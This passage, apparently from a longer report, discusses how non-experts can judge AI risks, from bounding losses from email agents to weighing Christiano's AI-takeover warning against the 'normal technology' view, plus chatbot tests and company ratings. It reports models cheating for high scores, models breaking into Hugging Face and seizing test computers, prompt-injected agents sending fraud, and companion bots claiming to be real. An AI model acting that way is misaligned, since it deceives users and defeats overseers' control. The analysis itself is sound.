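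Someone who knows that an agent can cost them at most £40 a month also knows that their expected loss is at most £40 a month. A sceptic may object that this isn't an assessment of risk because the likelihood is still unknown, but the limit on the expected loss holds whatever the likelihood. People do have to trust the bank to enforce a spending limit and the software to enforce a permission, but banks and permission systems have much longer track records than agents. Premise 1 is therefore true, but for losses that people can limit, the knowledge it requires is easier to get than the sceptic assumes.

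### Uncertainty without a single probability

Experts also have to describe risks whose odds they don't know, and a single percentage can hide how little evidence they have. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests alternatives. It mainly covers catastrophe caused by AI, but its ideas also apply to smaller risks.

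Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls its Belief. Four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The difference comes from the three unseen sides.

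Experts can express the same thing as three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a harm will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The probability leaves out ignorance and is C / (C + N).

Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. An expert who assigns 0.25 to the evidence for an event, 0.75 to the evidence against it and 0 to what is unknown gives a probability of 25% and claims to have all the evidence needed. An expert who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also gives 25% but knows almost nothing. Experts can also disagree less than it seems. Lohn discusses a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have thought the evidence for a catastrophe equally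 strong and disagreed only about the evidence against it.

Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Customers can ask the same questions. If a company answers that nobody has reported a leak, the customer can ask how anyone would have found out.

Ignorance also matters less when the possible loss is small. Suppose each roll of Lohn's die pays £3 and a star costs £12. The game loses money on average if the chance of a star is above 25%. That chance could be anywhere between 17% and 67%, so nobody can tell whether the game is worth playing. If a star costs only £4, the game loses money on average only if the chance is above 75%, so it is worth playing whatever is on the hidden sides.

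Lohn acknowledges that experts may be no better at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probability. The results also depend on how analysts interpret and combine the experts' answers. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and analysts treat the remaining percentages as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If analysts treat the remaining percentages as confidence that there will be no catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the method. The two questions are probably more useful to a lay person than the numbers.

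### Worst-case choice and minimax regret

Decision theorists have also developed rules that need no probabilities. In worst-case choice, also called maximin, a person picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances, and the person picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

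The two rules can lead to different choices about the email agent. Suppose the agent is worth £40 a month with payment access and £30 without. Suppose also that at most one attack succeeds in a year, and that a successful attack would cost £4,000 with payment access and £400 without.

| Option for one year | Result with no attack | Result with one attack | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
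| No agent | £0 | £0 | £0 | £480 |
| Agent without payment access | £360 | −£40 | −£40 | £120 |
| Agent with payment access | £480 | −£3,520 | −£3,520 | £3,520 |

Someone who uses worst-case choice will do without the agent, because every other option could lose money. Someone who uses minimax regret will choose the agent without payment access. If there is no attack, they will be £120 worse off than with payment access, and if there is one, they will be £40 worse off than without an agent.

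Savage called worst-case choice "ultrapessimistic", and Manski notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that someone who uses it will ignore trial data. Even decades of use without an attack wouldn't change the choice in the table, because an attack would still be possible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more extreme example in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. Someone finds a discarded plastic bag in a park, and a friend offers a bet. The finder pays a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, and otherwise receives a million pounds. A finder who uses worst-case choice has to refuse, because accepting could lose them a penny.

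Minimax regret gives the sensible answer here, since refusing could mean missing a million pounds and accepting could cost only a penny. But it has its own weakness, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses. Adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose the email agent's owner is also offered a bet that wins £600 if the attack comes and loses £600 if it doesn't. The largest regret becomes £600 for no agent, £640 for the agent without payment access and £1,080 for the bet. Under this rule, the owner should now do without the agent, only because they were offered a bet they will turn down. Manski replies that avoiding such reversals is not a virtue in itself. When a single option has the smallest maximum regret, no other option does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.

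Schwarz thinks people can always assign probabilities, even if only vague ones, and that all decision rules that don't use them are terrible. He admits he hasn't proved this for every such rule. A vague probability is often enough to tell whether the chance is above or below a break-even figure. Nobody knows the exact chance of finding that tetrahedron in the bag, but the bet is worth taking unless the chance is almost 100%.

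### Unlimited worst cases and the cost of caution

All these calculations depend on the worst loss a person has thought of, and a person can always think of a worse one. For example, the owner's inbox may contain a passport scan that a thief could use to borrow £40,000 in the owner's name. Counting that loss would lower the break-even probability for the agent without payment access from 10% to 0.1%. Someone who keeps imagining worse losses will end up refusing every agent.

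One reply is that doing without an agent can also have bad outcomes, such as missing a hospital letter in a crowded inbox. Another is to count only harms that someone can trace step by step from what the agent can access. The risk to the passport scan counts, and the owner can deal with it by moving the scan out of the inbox. This approach will miss harms that nobody has thought of, but so will any other calculation. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to motivate stronger AI policies, but they need the same caution, because almost any harm is highly plausible in his sense when there is hardly any evidence about it.

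The drawbacks of a precaution can also outweigh its benefits. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that makes it harder for an attacker to get data out of ChatGPT. It turns off agent mode and in-depth research, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, and makes shopping agents unavailable in personal accounts. OpenAI intends it for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, and warns that hidden instructions can still make answers wrong. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because it blocks the outgoing connection without relying on an AI's judgement. A journalist protecting a source may find it well worth the inconvenience, but someone with a personal account who mainly wants a shopping agent would lose it.

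Waiting for proof of safety is expensive too. Someone who refused the original agent until it had gone 300 months without a failure would give up £12,000 (300 × £40) to avoid a possible loss of £4,000. If they had used it from the start and stopped after the first such failure, they would have lost £4,000 at most. Waiting makes more sense if that loss would ruin them, or if other people's use will soon provide the evidence. Ma reported that even Willison, who has warned about these attacks for years, said the value people were getting from OpenClaw by "throwing caution to the wind" was hard to ignore.

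### Harms that a list of permissions leaves out

The permissions an owner gives an agent can also harm other people. An attacker who takes over Meta's imaginary Email-Bot could make it send fraudulent messages to its owner's friends. Suppose it writes to 200 of them and one in 50 loses £300. The friends lose £1,200 in total, which raises the total loss from an agent without payment access from £400 to £1,600 and lowers the break-even probability from 10% to 2.5%. But this calculation offsets the friends' losses with the owner's benefit of £40 a month, even though the friends receive none of it. To protect other people, the owner can limit the agent to writing drafts and deny it access to letters sent in confidence.

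Dependence on a companion bot is harder to deal with. A bot that can't access email or bank accounts or send anything would pass the three-part check, but it could still make a fifteen-year-old lonelier. Her parents can't calculate a break-even probability because they can't sensibly put a monetary value on a year of growing loneliness.

Her parents can still decide in advance what would make them end the trial. Before she starts, they could note how often she sees her friends and how well she sleeps, and agree with her on a date to check both again. If she is seeing much less of her friends by then, they won't know whether the bot is the cause, but they don't need proof to end the trial. The first check should be early, because she may find it harder to give up the companion after a year than after a month. They can also limit her to half an hour a day, though nobody knows whether that is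 little enough to prevent dependence.

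## Choosing between experts who disagree

A household can limit what its own agent might lose, but not what everyone else's AI systems might do. To assess a danger that could affect everybody, such as AI escaping human control, a lay person has to find someone who knows more. Under the sceptic's first premise, this is acceptable if the person has a reliable way to find such an expert. But people who look for an expert on this subject soon find several who disagree.

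In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig thought a lay person's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that novices can have evidence about the experts even if they can't follow the experts' own evidence. He discussed five kinds: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, each expert's credentials and ratings from people able to judge, interests and biases that might sway the experts, and how often each has been right before.

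Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned similar ideas into a checklist for people with a high school education and internet access. They should ask whether a speaker has the training and evidence to know, is honest, and responds to objections, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. When she tried the checklist on climate change, a simple web search led to a survey of research papers. Of those papers, 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none rejected the claim.

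### Two views from November 2026

AI is a harder case. On 9 November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Christiano believes that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July, they also took over the computers running the test. He fears that far more capable models could take control on a much larger scale.

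Christiano said that no model or reference class could supply a probability, so any figure was a personal opinion. He did say that the chance would be like a coin flip if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, which he doesn't expect. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On a podcast in November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to the blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

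*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) develops the view of AI as a normal technology. It argues that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The paper criticises the belief that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will remove such obstacles, as well as people who want to protect existing institutions from any change.

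The two sides agree on a good deal. Both expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Neither relies only on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want). Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available alignment methods, and he also wants better security and governance. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence, above all a society that can withstand harm and recover from it.

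Their main claims could both be true. AI might change hospitals slowly and still escape human control, and Kapoor and colleagues don't give a probability of takeover to compare with Christiano's. They disagree about how much obstacles matter. A drug company has to wait for permission to sell a drug, but an AI breaking into computers wouldn't. It would still need electricity, chips and probably human help, which people could try to withhold. The two sides also disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do research that has no easily checked answer.

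### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it and exoteric if outsiders can too. Christiano made both kinds. He pointed out that AI systems now complete about 40% of a set of freelance projects acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier, and anyone can look up such scores. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also argued that machine learning research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to make the same sudden progress in it, though he called it "messier" and more limited by computing power. Outsiders can't judge whether the two fields are similar enough for that.

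Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The freelance scores count somewhat against this view, since a computer program can't check a design project the way it can check a proof. But a client's project has a clear brief, which original research often lacks. A lay person can understand both pieces of evidence without knowing how much weight to give each.

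Someone who can't follow the arguments in a debate can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more, although he warns that a polished speaker may only be good at debating. Anderson's example is a person who insists that no fossils show one species turning into another, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of whale ancestors, and repeats the same sentence. Any listener can tell that this isn't an answer. If the person had replied that two of those ancestors were reptiles, it would have sounded like an answer, and the listener would have needed some zoology to know it was false.

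Christiano and Kapoor's group weren't replying to each other, so readers have no debate between them to follow. The blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to Christiano, raises some objections to his argument. An AI that seized control of its own grading might have no reason to go further, or people might notice while they could still stop it. Readers can check whether Christiano addresses these possibilities, but that won't tell them whether his answers are right.

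Anderson also distrusts people who withhold data without good reason or take their claims to the press before other experts have examined them. Christiano gave his warning in public lectures, and some of his evidence comes from company data that outsiders can't see. But the secrecy isn't his decision, and he complains about it himself. Kapoor and colleagues set out their position in a newsletter. AI technology can change before a journal finishes reviewing a paper about it, so this test may be too strict for both sides.

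Their credentials don't settle the matter either. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, as Prospect notes. Anderson ranks people in eight steps from lay people to the leaders of a field, but nobody is a leader in every field that matters here. Christiano's account of a takeover involves hacking, political persuasion, drones and new weapons. His work on training qualifies him better to explain why models cheat than to predict whether a government could regain control. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor's expertise in computer science doesn't necessarily extend to how quickly hospitals reorganise.

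A novice who relies on other people's ratings of experts also has to assess the raters. For example, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls Christiano one of the most calibrated people he has ever met, meaning that Christiano's confidence tends to match how often he is right. A novice weighing that praise would have to consider that Wiblin also urges his audience to take jobs that reduce the danger from AI.

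### When another supporter adds evidence

Goldman objects to novices simply siding with the majority. He argues that a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose someone thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, which makes the odds 1 to 1. An expert then endorses it. If this expert endorses 60% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, an endorsement is three times as likely when the claim is true. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives

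1 × 3 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a second expert is equally good and reaches the same opinion independently, the odds triple again:

1 × 3 × 3 = 9

That is 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second expert may have been influenced by the first, the novice needs a different ratio:

P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false)

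A pure follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 75%. The same is true of a follower who sometimes dissents, as long as the dissent doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio | Probability after both endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 60% | 20% | 3 | 90% |
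| Leans on the first but checks a little | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 80% |
| Copies the first 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 1 | 75% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 75% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a guru and fifty followers support the claim and two independent experts reject it. If each rejection is three times as likely when the claim is false, the odds that the claim is true are 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

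Some prominent experts share Christiano's concern. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't consider 10% unreasonable. It also reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to make some serious dangers worse but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction in the near term.

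Counting these people gives a misleading total. Extinction within ten years and a takeover within three are different events, so someone could accept Hubinger's figure and reject Christiano's warning, or the reverse. Their opinions may also have common origins, since Hubinger and Coxon were colleagues at Anthropic, and Christiano and Coxon have both worked at OpenAI.

Christiano's recent change of mind also depends partly on information from Anthropic. In the podcast, he said that reports from Anthropic and the research organisation METR had influenced him over the previous few days. The reports were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in speed within a year. According to Infobae, he said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results. If the data are misleading, Anthropic, METR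 and Christiano could all be wrong for the same reason.

METR's agreement is still some evidence if its researchers would have noticed a flaw and said so. Goldman allows that people who start from someone else's reasons can add evidence by testing those reasons critically. But outsiders can't tell whether METR's ratio is nearer 3 or nearer 1. They should be equally careful when counting experts on the other side. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan worked out a shared position before signing one essay, so their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to three.

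### Interests and selection

Goldman thinks novices can often easily find information about an expert's interests. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also choose more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

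It is less clear whether an AI company gains or loses when people believe its product is dangerous. The idea that the product could overpower governments may impress investors and customers, but it could also lead governments to restrict the product. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay about the factions in this debate, points out that business revenue motivates some factions and national security motivates others. Readers who miss these motives may misunderstand what a faction's proposals would do.

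Christiano has been on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, since September 2026. He says he speaks only for himself, and Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that he criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, the day after he joined. That makes it harder to dismiss him as a company spokesman. He also runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and alarm about AI helps some safety organisations raise money. But BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he told reporters the centre's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, which someone trying to raise money would be unlikely to say.

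Kapoor and colleagues published their essay to announce a new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), which will study the obstacles they consider neglected. Both sides therefore run organisations whose work will seem more important if people agree with them, so knowing this gives a novice little reason to favour either.

Selection is a subtler problem. People's opinions influence which jobs they take. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers think a takeover is likely. If 50 of them go into AI safety and only 10 of the other 900 do, then 50 of the 60 people in AI safety (83%) will think a takeover is likely, compared with 10% of all researchers. If those 50 were worried before they studied the evidence, their agreement is barely more informative than that of the guru's followers, because they would be worried and working in AI safety whether or not the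 danger was real.

According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012 to 2014 found that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. In a later survey, people who worked on AI safety and governance gave a median of about 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People who think the subject is silly may not answer such surveys, and they seldom join the public debate.

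Selection may work in the opposite direction at AI companies. People who consider the work too dangerous may never apply, or may leave as Coxon did, so the remaining staff could be less worried than others with the same knowledge. Hubinger's case shows that some worried people still work there.

None of this shows that worried experts are wrong, since some people go into AI safety because they have studied the evidence. An opinion that someone changed after joining the field is more informative than one they already held. Christiano said in November that over two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. But he did not start out as a sceptic. As thezvi notes, he might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing.

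### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge at first are ones anyone can check later. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

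Christiano says that he is happy with many of his past predictions about AI, but that progress has been much faster than he expected. This is his own summary, though it makes him look less like someone who habitually exaggerates. It also concerns AI's abilities rather than its risks, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions did not predict their views of long-run risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades to unfold, which can't be checked for a long time.

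If one expert gave a 1% chance of an AI takeover within three years and another gave 15%, three years without a takeover would favour the first expert by a factor of only about 1.2. If a takeover did happen, people would learn who was right too late to act on it.

Some predictions about the steps leading up to a takeover will be easier to check. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, even people who can't understand them will know that one obstacle is weakening.

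### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman and Anderson identified real signs of reliability, but argues that lay people need expertise to use those signs well in a persistent dispute.

Lay people have trouble judging whether experts are independent enough of one another. Scientists have to rely on their colleagues because nobody can repeat all the experiments in a field, and a biologist may accept the theory of evolution without being an expert on it. If they rely on one another too much, their agreement is worthless as evidence, but the right amount differs between fields, and only someone who knows the field can recognise it. A lay person can find out that Christiano relies on METR, but can't tell whether he relies on it too much.

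The other criteria have similar problems. People who spread doubt about climate change can prepare for debates, and they have recruited scientists with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They also accuse climate scientists of needing grants, and many of those scientists do need them. Even a mechanic's track record is hard to judge, since a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

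In the experiment with a coding agent, people who could program missed most of the silent errors. Levy is therefore too optimistic when he says that ChatGPT's success is easy to see because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. He has even more reason to be pessimistic about track records than he realises.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in someone else's field, as when a virologist decides whether a lockdown is worth its economic cost. Such judgements tend to be unreliable. Levy argues that novices who choose between disputing experts do much the same with less training. In his view, people use criteria such as credentials to extend trust they already have. A Princeton professor will impress someone who already trusts universities, but not someone who distrusts them. If a person trusts the wrong institutions, checking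 credentials will lead them to trust the wrong experts too.

Levy would therefore rather improve the conditions in which people trust. When trade grew beyond small communities, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to guarantee quality and credit. Levy wants something similar for information. Reliable news sources would reach more people, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-supported claims. He admits that governments or companies might abuse this power. Applied to AI, his proposal would favour publishing the kind of data that METR saw, so that other specialists could look for mistakes. Christiano has asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which requires outsiders to have access to the evidence.

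Levy's argument is convincing for the question of whether AI will take over within three years. Goldman didn't claim that the criteria would help much in such cases either, and he called the situation of many novices "daunting". But some uses of the criteria need hardly any expertise. Anyone can see that three people signed the same essay, or that two experts cite the same unpublished data. Novices can't work out whom to believe from these facts, but can use them to avoid becoming too confident. Levy's objection also matters less when experts agree, and they agree that prompt injection is a real danger to agents that read strangers' messages.

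### What a novice can still do

Experts who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. The security specialists Hed Kovetz and Matt Fredrikson differ over how far to trust an agent, but Fredrikson monitors his, and the two may well agree about unmonitored agents. Most users don't monitor their agents, so the disagreement may not apply to them. Users can also set a spending limit without knowing whether Christiano is right.

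Voters can't always narrow the question that far. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts have reached a consensus, and they haven't reached one on AI takeover. Even the specialists in the Delphi study disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. But treating the risk as zero isn't suspending judgement, because it amounts to siding with the most optimistic experts. Voters can also act while suspending judgement. Someone who would support a safety measure if the chance of takeover were 1% doesn't have to decide whether it is 1% or 15%.

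It also helps to look for claims that both sides accept. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because an opponent is more likely to object if a claim is false. Kapoor and colleagues argue that society will change slowly, which would be easier to defend if AI were improving slowly. They still expect rapid improvement, and this is better evidence than the same opinion from another person in AI safety. The evidence is imperfect, though, because both sides follow many of the same published results.

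Both sides also want to know how far AI has begun to automate AI research. A voter who can't choose between them could support requiring companies to disclose more about this. The disclosures could provide a warning if Christiano is right, and could also show if AI research is meeting the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues expect. Stronger protection against cyberattacks would be useful whichever side is right.

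But the two sides disagree about some things voters may have to decide. Christiano thinks AI development should probably slow down now. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. A voter deciding on a pause can't rely on the points where the two sides agree, and has to compare the harm of delaying useful technology unnecessarily with the harm of slowing down too late.

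## Testers, ratings and insurers as substitutes for personal knowledge

Someone who steps into a lift can rely on inspections instead of having to choose between two engineers who disagree about it. In Britain, the law requires a competent person to examine a workplace passenger lift every six months, and the owner has to repair any dangerous fault. Similarly, a company must give a regulator its trial results before it can sell a new drug. Doctors and patients then report side effects, and the regulator can change the leaflet or withdraw the drug.

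Hardly any passenger or patient could repeat these checks. They can rely on them because independent testers publish enough for other specialists to find mistakes, careless makers and testers face consequences, and accidents lead to changes. If all this were true of AI bots, non-technical people would have a reliable way to find someone who knows, which the sceptic's first premise requires. So far it is only partly true. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, pointed out in a warning about AI toys that most toys have to pass safety tests before they go on sale, while children still lack meaningful safeguards for AI.

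### A voting test that anyone can check

Voting rules are easy to test chatbots on because they have official answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and three Google products answered voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

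Accuracy depended more on the bot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The overall rate for the seven bots was 13.9%, so if each answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time on average. A Claude user who had read only the overall figure would have greatly underestimated the risk of error.

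In one answer that NPR saw, Claude told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they really were. The voter could have caught this mistake by checking an official website, without knowing anything about how Claude works.

Anthropic questioned whether the test was fair. The testers had sent some of their questions through the developer interface, which lets a program question a model automatically, and a company spokesman said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. If so, the one-in-three figure may not apply to the product that voters use. The testers replied that they had compared the interface with Claude's website and got similar results, but that comparison was an internal study.

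An outsider could help settle the matter by typing 50 of the questions into the website and checking the answers against official sources. About 17 answers would be wrong if the one-in-three figure is right, and about 5 if Claude is as accurate as ChatGPT was. The testers could have expected the objection. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes an earlier test that also used developer interfaces, and acknowledges that this isn't exactly how people use chatbots.

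Other testers have reported very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. States United found that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% in autumn 2025 to 0% that winter. The testers asked different questions at different times and had to decide what to count as an error. States United, for example, didn't count omissions in its 0% figure, although ChatGPT left out candidates in its answers to nearly 90% of the group's questions about races for governor.

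Public tests sometimes lead companies to fix their chatbots. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a report by AlgorithmWatch on the 2024 German state elections, describes how the group's research had already improved Copilot's safeguards in German. The group could do much less with other chatbots because it couldn't get enough data about them.

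### How one group rates companion bots

No official website lists the right answers for a chatbot to give a lonely teenager. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* rates these bots "unacceptable" for everyone under 18, after judging them against eight principles. Under the general method described in Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments*, testers imitate how young people use a product, in both single questions and longer conversations, and add some standard industry tests. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* reports that, in a related assessment of chatbots as mental health support, "unacceptable" meant that harm was too likely and its consequences too serious.

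Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that companion bots routinely told testers they were real and had emotions, despite disclaimers. Parents can check this themselves in an evening, but not the warning that such bots may cause compulsive attachment in vulnerable teenagers. The group calls the long-term effects on development unclear. An adult posing as a fifteen-year-old can record a bot's replies but can't observe how a year of them would affect a real teenager. The rating is therefore good evidence of how the bots behave but much weaker evidence of how often they harm someone.

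Other researchers have found similar behaviour with different questions. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts of the kind people send to a companion. All four models tested encouraged companionship, for example by agreeing with users when they shouldn't, more often than they set boundaries. These were general-purpose models rather than companion apps, but the result makes it less likely that Common Sense Media's testers had simply provoked a few odd replies.

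Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating is partly a value judgement, and it doesn't help much in choosing between products. The AI features in Google Search received the same rating, though few parents would consider them as risky as an AI boyfriend. The descriptions of what went wrong are more useful.

In October 2026 the group also gave ChatGPT for Teens this rating, with more figures this time. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts, which testers sent before and after OpenAI launched the product in August. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that 390 of the prompts concerned mental health, and that three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of these needed a crisis response. The teen version, which came with more safety promises, gave a hotline number in 23% of those 201 cases, compared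 with 33% for the earlier version of ChatGPT.

Testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to AP's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, parents learn that if they link accounts during a crisis, they may get no warning for the first few hours. But in that case the test wouldn't show whether alerts work a week later.

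AP also notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. That funding is a reason to distrust its lenient ratings, but not this unfavorable one. A group that campaigns for children's safety may also be biased toward harsh ratings, so it helps that anyone with two accounts can repeat the test of the alerts.

### A ranking of AI companies

Some people would rather choose a bot by its maker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It collected the evidence, and seven specialists in AI and its governance graded the companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta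 a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The reviewers relied on public reports, benchmark results, news articles and a survey that only five of the nine companies returned. They didn't test the companies' products themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

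Some indicators also depend on whether a company cooperates or agrees with the institute, such as whether it answered the survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reject that policy. Mistral, which came last, complained that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. That may excuse a low score on some indicators, but Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, which the institute found it had not done.

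Anthropic came first in this ranking, but its bot was the least accurate in the voting test. Both results can be right, because the ranking mostly measures how a company prepares for dangerous abilities and how openly it reports on them. That has little to do with whether its bot gives the right deadline in Michigan. The ranking also covers companies rather than particular bots. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, three months before Meta released Muse, so Meta's D+ doesn't measure how safe Muse is.

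### How quickly a test result ages

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests what the most capable models can do. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported. The institute then spent five months building a much better defended network called Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

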